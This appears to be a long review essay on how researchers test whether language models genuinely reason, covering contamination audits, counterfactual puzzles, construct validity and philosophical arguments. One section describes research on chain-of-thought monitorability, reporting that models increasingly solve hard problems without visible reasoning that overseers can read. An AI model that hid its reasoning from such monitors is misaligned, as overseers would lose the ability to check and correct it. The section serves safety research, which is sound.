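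Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute compared models' answers to visual puzzles with the rules the models gave for them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer a rule from them and apply it to a new grid. Reasoning models did very well, but the rules they gave often relied on what the researchers call "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose the intended rule is to keep the tallest shape. If the tallest shape is also blue in every grid, "keep the blue shape" gives the same answers. The shortcut fits everything the solver has seen, so it isn't a logical error, but it would fail on a grid where the tallest shape was red.

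The study is good evidence that a correct answer can come with a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. It is weaker evidence about how the models found their answers, because the rule a model writes down may not be the one it used. Testing the models on grids where the two rules give different answers would help show which one they follow.

### A mirage in a very small model

Another team at Arizona State University reached a broad negative conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained a model with only about 600,000 weights on letter puzzles. In a simplified example, the model has to replace each letter of A B C D with the next one in the alphabet, then do the same to the result. It writes B C D E as an intermediate step and then answers C D E F.

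The model performed poorly when a puzzle combined familiar operations in a new way, needed slightly more steps than the training examples, or contained a meaningless extra symbol. A little more training fixed each problem, but only for the pattern it covered. The team concluded that the apparent reasoning in a chain of thought may be a copy of patterns from the training data.

Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that results from such a small model reveal little about reasoning models, which developers could build only once language models had become much more capable. The puzzles also list the operations to perform, so the solver never has to choose an approach or abandon one that fails. Solving them would not count as a search in Nwadike's sense. The study also does not compare the model with people, who do worse on unfamiliar problems too.

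One advantage of small models is that researchers know exactly what was in the training data. The study shows that a model can learn to write correct steps without learning to recombine them. But its general conclusion needs evidence from large models, and some of that evidence is against it. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed swapped programming symbols almost perfectly in short programs.

### Hard problems without visible steps

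*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that because a standard language model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single pass, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must go through the written text at some point. Models have since become able to do more before writing anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and measured the length of tasks by how long they take people. It found that the length of task models can complete 50% of the time without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year.

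In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This matters for safety arguments that rely on reading the reasoning. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

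The ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to come largely from better pre-training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models were better at this when they had lower perplexity after pre-training, meaning they were less uncertain about the next token. Some changes to the network's design helped too. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped network, which sends information through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping allows a longer search in one pass, but a fixed number of loops still limits the search.

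Training can also tie the written steps more closely to the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output. The chains became more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose chains nobody had deliberately degraded. How much the steps matter therefore depends partly on training, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

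When a model answers a hard question immediately, researchers have no written steps to check for validity or influence. The model may still have reasoned by Nwadike's definition if it carried out the search internally, but researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

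## Several tests on the same models: where the verdicts agree and conflict

Most studies of reasoning in language models use one kind of test. When two studies disagree, the tests may conflict, or the teams may have used different models and problems. A few researchers have given the same models several tests, which removes some of that doubt. Their results are evidence of whether the tests have what psychologists call convergent validity, meaning that different tests meant to measure the same property agree.

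### Knights, knaves and a memorisation score

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be telling the truth, because Ann would then be a knight who had lied about him. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, he can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true. So Ben is a knight, and Ann, who called him a knave, is a knave.

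A program can generate such puzzles, make small changes to them and work out the new answers. Xie and colleagues used this to define a memorisation score:

- score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, the share still solved is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The model solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

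The formula doesn't detect memorization directly. A solver that had never seen the puzzles, and got each one right half the time by luck, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Comparing a model's scores on puzzles from its training data with its scores on new ones is more informative. Xie and colleagues generally found higher scores on the training puzzles.

The researchers further trained Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two characters to eight. In the main experiments, the models saw only the puzzles and their final answers. After training, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all the training puzzles with three or five characters. On the eight-character training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5.

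The models also got better at the puzzles in general, since training on one size usually raised accuracy on the others. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles at first, but after training on 10,000 of them without worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. Llama3-8B improved somewhat even when every training answer was wrong about at least one character, although GPT-4o-mini did not.

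As Llama3-8B's training continued, its memorisation score rose, even though the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a small change fell. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while the share falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score doubles from 0.18 to 0.36.

The researchers fitted probes to Llama3-8B's internal states for 200 true and 200 false statements about a puzzle. Around the middle layers, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly, and far better than they did before the model's extra training. But the researchers tested the probes on the same 400 statements they had used to fit them. Each state consists of thousands of numbers, so a probe can separate 400 examples partly by luck, which makes the improvement over the original model better evidence than the near-perfect separation.

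When the researchers swapped the two words, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models' accuracy fell nearly to zero. The same trained model could therefore solve new puzzles and represent which statements were true, but still fail a counterfactual test.

### Three tests of one benchmark

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied three tests to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They tested six models, again including GPT-4o-mini.

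First, the researchers searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences turned up in the results along with the correct answer, which happened for 13.8% of the questions. Next, they had GPT-4o reword about 100 other questions to refer to people and things indirectly. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Finally, they hid a wrong answer option or one word of a question and asked the models to supply it. They flagged a question if a model produced the exact word or at least half of the option's text. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

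Reddy and Karmakar report that all three tests rank the subject areas in the same order, with science and technology the most contaminated, followed by professional subjects, social sciences and humanities. The web search and the hidden-text test give that order, although the web search found similar rates outside science and technology, between 10% and 13%. The rewording results don't fit the order. Ethics, one of the humanities, tied with law for the largest loss, at 19.8 points, while mathematics lost 5.1 and biology 8.3. None of the six reworded subjects is among the 15 that the web search ranked as most contaminated.

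The agreement also fails when the comparison is between models:

| Model | Questions flagged | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 58.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 52.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.6% | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 83.3% | 68.8% |

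The number of questions flagged for each model in the hidden-text test was practically unrelated to the accuracy the model lost in the rewording test, with a correlation of about −0.1. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had more flagged questions than Llama-3.3-70B but lost less than half as much accuracy. If both tests measured reliance on memory, models with more flagged questions should have lost more accuracy.

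GPT-4o shows the sharpest apparent conflict, with 72.9% of questions flagged and no loss of accuracy after rewording, but its original score may be wrong. The original scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are the only accuracies in the rewording test that don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 96. The audit's breakdown by subject also implies that the two models together got about 69% of the original questions right, while their scores in the table average 56%. If the breakdown is correct, the two models lost about 15 points on average, and the loss across all six models was 11.5 points instead of 7. The tests would still disagree about the DeepSeek models, which had the most flagged questions but lost far less accuracy than Llama or Qwen.

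DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a fault in the set-up. The model scored 29%, where guessing would give about 25%, and it never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly. Reddy and Karmakar propose that it stores the benchmark in a compressed, conceptual form. A simpler explanation is that their program misread its answers, perhaps because a reasoning model writes so much before answering.

The flags are weak evidence of memorization, because a model that predicts text well can often guess a missing word. The audit had no newly written questions for comparison, like the 2025 competition problems that revealed Qwen2.5's memorization of older ones. It also didn't measure how much contamination raised the scores, which would mean comparing accuracy on contaminated and clean questions. The estimate for science and technology, 5.4 points, comes from multiplying the reported accuracy by the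 share of contaminated questions and a fixed factor (0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054).

### When the right answer disappears

A model asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra or Perth might choose Canberra because the word often appears near the question in its training data. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) removes that possibility by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", so the model has to reject Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), covers 16 models.

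The team used MMLU and a set of university-entrance questions from Spain that had never been public. The table shows accuracy on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU, right option replaced | Private exam | Private exam, right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
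| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger loss on the public benchmark as a sign of contamination. But the models can hardly have memorised the private questions, so most of the loss must have another cause.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, while choosing at random would score about 25%, so it must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". The researchers note that this option is common in exams but usually wrong, so a model may have learned to pass over it. That is a weakness, but it differs from remembering the answers to particular questions. The two reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost the smallest shares of their accuracy, perhaps because they check each option before choosing.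 The team did not test people, who may also be reluctant to pick this option.

GPT-4o lost 26 points on MMLU in this test, but almost none when Apple's team changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Either result alone would give the wrong idea of how stable its answers are.

### Following one question through two tests

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests whether a model fails on the same questions that it has memorised, which averages can't show. It pairs well-known riddles with questions that sound like riddles but whose correct answer is the literal one. Nine models looked for a clever answer to about half of these literal questions. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and compared its continuation with the original. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word.

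When a model had memorised a riddle more fully, it was more likely to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to answer the matching plain question correctly (odds ratio 0.76). These ratios would change a 50% chance of success to 59% and 43%. The memory test and the altered-question test agree about individual items, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between their averages. The effects are modest, though, so memorisation explains only part of the models' success and failure.

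*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) separates the effect of familiar wording from that of difficulty by rewriting well-known puzzles to make them trivial, then moving the trivial versions to a new setting. On a set of 64 problems, eight of the nine models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. All nine improved by 5 to 19 points when the setting changed. The models could therefore solve many of the easy problems, but familiar wording led them to recall the wrong solution.

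Similar failures can also have different causes inside different models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed the names in GSM8K problems or rewrote figures such as "$5" as "5 dollars". They then took 60 problems that each model had solved only in the original form and copied the model's internal activity on the original into its run on the altered version, one layer at a time.

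| Model | Problems solved only in the original form | Failures repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

The first column leaves out problems that a model solved only in the altered form, so it overstates the fall in average accuracy. In the patching tests, the researchers could usually repair Llama's failures by correcting activity at a single layer, but they could hardly ever repair the other two models' failures that way. Qwen had the fewest failures, but they were the hardest to repair, so we would learn little about what had gone wrong inside the models by ranking them on behaviour.

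### How each method can mislead

A test gives a false pass when a model succeeds without using the ability being tested, and a false fail when the model has the ability but fails for another reason.

| Method | What researchers change | What they hold fixed | What they judge | Source of a false pass | Source of a false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | the questions | style and difficulty | a model | the new questions closely resemble old ones | the new questions are harder |
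| Unfinished or hidden text | how much of a question the model sees | the question | an item | later training hides the memory | the model guesses the text, or remembers it without needing it |
| Counterfactual task | one rule | the rest of the task | a model | the changed rule is common in training data | habit overrides a procedure the model has |
| Symbolic perturbation | names and numbers | the solution method | a model or an item | narrow rules cover all the numbers tried | slips in arithmetic |
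| Irrelevant remark | one added sentence | the answer | a model | the remark is too obviously irrelevant | the remark seems to matter |
| "None of the other answers" | the correct option | the question and the wrong options | a model | the wrong options are easy to reject | the model avoids an option that is usually wrong |
| Growing size | the number of steps | the rule | a model at each size | a shortcut works at every size | small errors add up |
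| Mechanistic analysis | internal activity | the model's weights | a circuit | the circuit works only on the chosen examples | a sound method looks unfamiliar |
| Altered chain of thought | a written step | the question | a step | the alteration disrupts the model in other ways | the model notices the error and corrects it |

Several of the false fails occur because models default to what usually works, even when they can add in base 9, reject three wrong options or answer a plain question. The false passes more often occur because the test uses a narrow set of problems that a limited method can solve.

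Tests for contamination often produce both false positives and false negatives. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites an evaluation of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. Some audits compared the suspect text with text that differed in subject or style, so they detected that difference instead of contamination. Others used too few examples to detect anything. One detector in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports contamination for scores above 0.8, no contamination for scores below 0.6, and no verdict for scores in between. Studies of reasoning rarely allow for an inconclusive result.

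Reasoning models are even harder to audit for contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when developers train a model on test questions and then apply further reinforcement learning, the contamination becomes harder to detect.

Two contamination tests can give conflicting results even when their questions come from the same papers. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) made two sets of questions from mathematics and physics papers. For one set they blanked out words in the abstracts, and for the other an OpenAI model wrote problems based on the theorems. Models usually did slightly worse at filling the blanks when a paper had appeared after their training data ended, which suggests that they remembered some of the earlier papers. On the theorem problems, however, the models did about 2 points better on the newer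 papers.

The team then took 40 papers from the public training data of the model OLMo2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the written problems. So a model can have seen a paper without its score dropping on questions from later papers. This is a false pass if the aim is to find out what was in the training data, but it may be a fair one if the aim is to test reasoning, because having read a paper may not help much with a new problem that takes several steps.

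### Two conflicts worked through

Suppose a model adds every pair of two-digit numbers correctly. It passes symbolic perturbation, because changing the numbers doesn't lead to wrong answers. Researchers then look inside and see that it uses the method Anthropic's team found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines an estimate of the total with a rule for the last digit. Anyone who requires a general algorithm will say the model has failed.

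These verdicts are compatible, because the first covers only the numbers tried and the second helps predict where the method will fail. For example, the sum of 364,218 and 519,377 is 883,595. A model that used the same method with a poor estimate would get the last digit right but the tens wrong, and might answer 883,575 or 883,605. Someone who adds in columns and forgets a carry always gets an answer that is too small, by 10, 100 or another power of ten. Researchers could therefore use a model's errors on long sums to check which method it is using. They could still disagree about whether a method that works only for short numbers counts as reasoning, but they would agree on what the model can do.

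The second conflict comes from the knights and knaves puzzles. After training, Llama3-8B could solve new puzzles of sizes it had not trained on, but hardly any in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Swapping the two words leaves the logic unchanged, yet it did much more harm than giving the roles new names or reordering the statements. A model that had never learned the logic should have failed after all three changes. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model kept treating knights as truthful even in puzzles where they lie. The programming experiments with swapped plus and minus signs produced the same pattern.

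On this reading, the new puzzles tested whether the model could do the logic, and the exchanged words tested whether it could set aside a familiar meaning. Failing the second test is not evidence that the model solved the other puzzles from memory, but it still matters because a model that ignores a stated definition will make mistakes in real work.

### What agreement should look like

Psychologists call a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that two tests of the same construct should produce scores that rise and fall together. The tests should also agree with each other more than with tests of something else, a condition called discriminant validity. Without it, tests of reasoning could agree only because they all measure knowledge.

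Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both conditions in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. The reasoning benchmarks met the first condition because they ranked the models in similar orders. But their rankings matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. The researchers also tried to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. Their predictions were barely more accurate when they gave each model separate scores for reasoning and knowledge than when they gave it one score for both.

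Benchmarks tended to agree if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model. In a joint analysis, sharing a format had about twice the effect on agreement that sharing a concept did (0.275 against 0.138). New tests of reasoning often use a new format as well, so the format may explain some of their disagreement with earlier tests. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that two benchmarks sometimes rank models in opposite orders even when their examples cover the same topic.

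Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks. A strong recent model will beat GPT-3.5 at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will seem to agree if the models differ enough. Most of their benchmarks were also ordinary ones, without changed rules or interventions inside the model. For tests of reasoning, it would be more informative to compare models of similar overall strength and check whether those that lose more accuracy when the numbers change also lose more when a rule changes.

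Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down such expectations before they build a test. This would give them a nomological network, an explicit map of how a capability should relate to particular tasks and other capabilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Freiesleben starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence, drawing a logical conclusion and planning. People who reason well also tend to have a good working memory, while reasoning should be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers would build at least one benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the results from many models fit the map.

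If they don't fit, either the benchmarks or the map could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for designing them are still immature. Changing the map changes what "reasoning" means, so two teams with different maps are studying different things under one name. One objection is that the relations found in people may not hold for language models. Freiesleben accepts this and treats the human theory as a starting point, partly because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. Another objection comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who argues that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores, which correlations alone can't prove.

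A map for the tests of reasoning might include these predictions:

- Memorising a question helps a model with that question but not with a version that needs a different answer.
- Models that cope well with new numbers also cope well with changed rules, after allowing for how common each rule is in training data.
- A model's results don't depend on whether it chooses an option or writes its own answer.
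- Disabling the circuit for one step harms every version of a problem that needs that step.

The riddle study supports the first prediction. There is very little evidence from the same models on the second. The benchmark comparison counts against the third, and Llama's use of the same neurons for sums and calendar questions is consistent with the last.

### The missing comparison

So far, the tests agree most on general points. Memory and skill can grow together in one model, and familiar wording or meanings can stop a model from using an ability it has. When researchers alter a question, scores have often, though not always, dropped less for models trained to reason at length. The tests agree much less about particular models. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, and nobody can yet predict the second result from the first.

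Combining the existing results won't fill this gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety but did not calculate an overall effect because the studies' methods differed too much. For example, separate teams have studied how Llama3-8B does arithmetic, tested it on school math problems with changed numbers, and trained it on knights-and-knaves puzzles, but they used different questions and sometimes different versions of the model.

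No published study appears to have used all four main methods on the same models and questions. Xie and colleagues came closest, with new puzzles, small changes, an exchanged rule and an examination of the model's internal states. But they only read those states and did not alter them, so they could not show that the model used the information they found there. They also tried to predict from the internal states which solved puzzles the model would still solve after a small change. On three-character puzzles, their predictions scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

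A fuller experiment would use several hundred questions and a range of models with public weights. For each question, researchers would check whether the model has memorized it, then change the question's numbers, change one of its rules, and patch the circuit that seems to produce the answer. They could then see whether one test's result predicts the others for the same question, and whether it does so equally well in every model.

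## Is "genuine reasoning" one thing?

Suppose researchers did run every test on the same models and questions. They would learn how well a pass on one test predicts a pass on another, but they would still have to decide what they had been measuring. There are four main answers:

- Reasoning is one property, which each test measures imperfectly.
- "Reasoning" covers several properties that can occur separately: success on new problems, invariance, success under new rules, and steps that really produce the answer.
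- Reasoning is a matter of degree, so one system can do more of it than another.
- The word adds nothing to a description of what a system does.

Some of these could be true at the same time. They also leave open whether behaviour alone could ever show that a model genuinely reasons, however many tests it passed. The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough is older than language models.

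### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This idea underlies the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

Block imagines a huge team writing down every conversation that would fit into an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. A simple machine stores them all. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would reply sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits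 any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

Such a machine would be impossibly large. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the size doesn't matter because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if it would apply to something unintelligent, even something nobody could build.

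This reply protects the argument about definitions, but a real model's size limits how much it can store. Llama3-8B has 8 billion weights, which hold 128 billion bits at the usual 16 bits each. The sum of two six-digit numbers takes up to 21 bits to store, so a table that filled the entire model would have room for about 6 billion sums. There are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers. If a model of that size could add nearly any pair chosen at random, it would have to be calculating in some way. The same argument doesn't work for three-digit numbers, because a table of all 810,000 sums would fit easily.

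Good enough behaviour can thus rule out a plain lookup table, but it can't show which method a model uses instead. Block doesn't require that method to be human. He argues that if Martians behaved just as people do, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked differently. He thinks his machine lacks intelligence because its processing lacks a certain "richness", which he tentatively links to abstract principles of learning and problem-solving but does not define. This is little help in judging the methods researchers have found in actual models, such as Claude's combination of an estimate and a last digit. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the whole argument and holds that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

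### Failing without lacking the ability

If reasoning is one property, we need to explain why the same model passes some tests and fails others. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is a possible explanation. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction by contrasting a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the correct past tense with an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

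Researchers can find out which kind of failure they have seen by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because Nim didn't need to speak, his failure was better evidence that he lacked the ability.

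Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same thinking to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and they describe three things that can hide it:

- **Extra demands.** Models often seem better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask them which sentence is better.
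- **Too little computation.** One experimental model can revise its internal state many times before it answers. In a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, it had to say which were too big when someone needed larger jars. After a few revisions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
- **Interference.** A small network can develop a general method for adding and still do badly on new sums until later training clears away the answers it had memorised.

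They also describe a study that compared models unfairly with people. It found that people did better on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models matched or outperformed the people.

A determined defender could use this approach to excuse any failure. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They don't assume that models have aims, so they have to explain what trying means for a machine. One lucky success under unusual conditions would not count as reliable.

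An obstacle therefore excuses a model's failure only if the model does better once the obstacle is removed. Worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9, so a large part of its failure was one of performance rather than ability. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at the Tower of Hanoi after the limit on output was eased.

A model can also fail consistently while using real knowledge. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round and consistently goes the wrong way. The information on the map still explains the route they take. Llama3-8B may have done something similar when it kept treating knights as truthful in puzzles where they lie.

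This evidence helps to show that models have particular abilities, such as adding in base 9. Showing that one property underlies all the tests would take more evidence. If there is such a property, a model's results should agree across tests once researchers have removed the obstacles from each one, but nobody has yet tried this on a range of models.

### Several abilities under one name

Some evidence already suggests that a model can have some of these properties without others. Llama3-8B coped with new logic puzzles but not with puzzles in which words had been exchanged, and the models trained on mismatched search records solved mazes without writing valid steps.

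However, properties can belong together even when one occurs without the other. Reading small print and telling red from green are both part of eyesight, though some people can do the first and not the second. The single word causes trouble only when someone has to decide whether a person can do a particular job, such as wiring a plug with coloured leads, because a general report of "good eyesight" doesn't show whether they can tell the colours apart.

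Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of precision for the related word "understanding" in *Machine understanding*. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the strength of gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance. One scientist says the table understands falling objects better because it scores higher. Another prefers the formula because it captures how distance depends on time. The two scientists agree on every fact about the programs. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers should say which sense of understanding they mean, and whether they treat a test score as understanding itself or only as evidence of it.

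Researchers can divide a concept too finely. If every new test defines a new property, the list keeps growing and reflects the history of the experiments more than anything about the models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "specificity problem" for the general difficulty of deciding which features a concept requires. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. A machine without feelings might still have beliefs if this discomfort only accompanies belief in people, but not if it is part of what a belief is. Researchers must likewise decide whether features of human thought, such as its reliance on conscious steps, are part of reasoning or only accompany it in people. A sensible rule would be to separate two properties only when their test results differ repeatedly, in many models, for reasons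 that researchers can explain.

### How much reasoning?

Nearly all the tests produce percentages, which makes it natural to say that some models reason more than others. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, offers two measures that would make this exact, although Højer's aim is to persuade researchers to stop using the word. Here κ(x) stands for the list of probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token after the text x:

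- Transformation invariance: V(κ(x), κ(t(x))) ≤ ε, for every change t that preserves the logic
- Inferential invariance: κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x by a given rule

V measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose that after the question about Mia's stickers, a model gives "42" a probability of 0.90, "43" 0.06 and "41" 0.04. Changing Mia's name to Ravi changes these probabilities to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.20, so V is 0.10. The model's ε must therefore be at least 0.10.

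The other measure, δ, is how far a model falls short of certainty when a conclusion follows. Suppose a text says that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining. If a model gives "off" a probability of 0.97 as the next word about the match, its δ for that rule is at least 0.03. A perfectly logical model would score zero on both measures. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a program that always answers 42 has an ε of zero.

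Højer proposes experiments with small models but reports no measurements, and the formulas would need some work before anyone could use them on ordinary questions. If a model begins one answer with "So" and another with "Therefore", V could be close to 1 even though both answers end in 42. The formula covers changing a name from Mia to Ravi but not changing a number from 27 to 64, because new numbers change the correct answer and should therefore change the probabilities. The condition applies to every change, so a model that fails on one strange rewording in a thousand can have the same ε as a model that fails on all of them.

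Even perfect measurements might not put models in a single order. One model might have an ε of 0.02 and a δ of 0.30, and another an ε of 0.15 and a δ of 0.05. Someone would have to decide how much ε and δ each matter before saying which model reasons more. So measuring reasoning by degree still leaves open whether it is one property or several. The evidence so far fits best with several properties, each of which a model can have in degrees.

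### Is "reasoning" the wrong word?

Højer's main argument is that common definitions of reasoning require logical and systematic thinking, and language models don't work that way. A language model is a Markov process, meaning that its next step depends only on its present state, which is the text it can currently take in. Training makes its probabilities match those in a large body of text. Nothing in that procedure enforces logic, so any logic in the output comes from the training text, and there is no guarantee that the output will stay logical. Højer would call the process "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

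Most of this is accurate, but being a Markov process doesn't distinguish systems that reason from those that don't. A program that adds numbers column by column is also a Markov process, since its next state depends only on its current one. So is Lean, which checks proofs with complete rigour. In these programs, the probability of each next state is 0 or 1.

The description also leaves out how a model calculates its probabilities. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far more than Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. No model can store a separate list of probabilities for each text, so it has to calculate them. Mechanistic researchers try to find out whether that calculation follows anything like logical steps, which we can't learn from calling the model "Markov". Højer accepts that the network hides this structure, but doubts that it should change the overall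 picture of a system trained to produce the most likely next token.

Grzankowski and colleagues criticise arguments of this type more generally. A critic who says that "it only predicts the next token" rules out reasoning would have to show that explaining a model's output by token prediction competes with explaining it by reasoning, and that the first explanation is better. Often the two don't compete. Someone's neurons explain why they reach for an umbrella, and so does their belief that it's raining. Similarly, predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic task. Models are trained to predict the next token, and a model might do so by reasoning or by other means.

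The explanation about tokens is not clearly better either, because it fits any output and so predicts none in particular. Superficial pattern matching is a rival explanation that researchers can test, because it implies that a model will fail when small details change. Grzankowski and his co-authors, two of whom work at Google, rebut an argument against reasoning in models but do not offer one in favour. They would accept that models have beliefs and desires in a thin sense, but they urge caution about more demanding mental abilities, in which they include rational deliberation.

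Højer's point about guarantees is stronger, since training doesn't make a model consistent. But if reasoning requires a guarantee, nothing that makes mistakes can reason. "Inference" isn't clearly a better word, because logicians use it to mean drawing a conclusion, which is close to what people already meant by "reasoning", and engineers use it to mean running a trained model.

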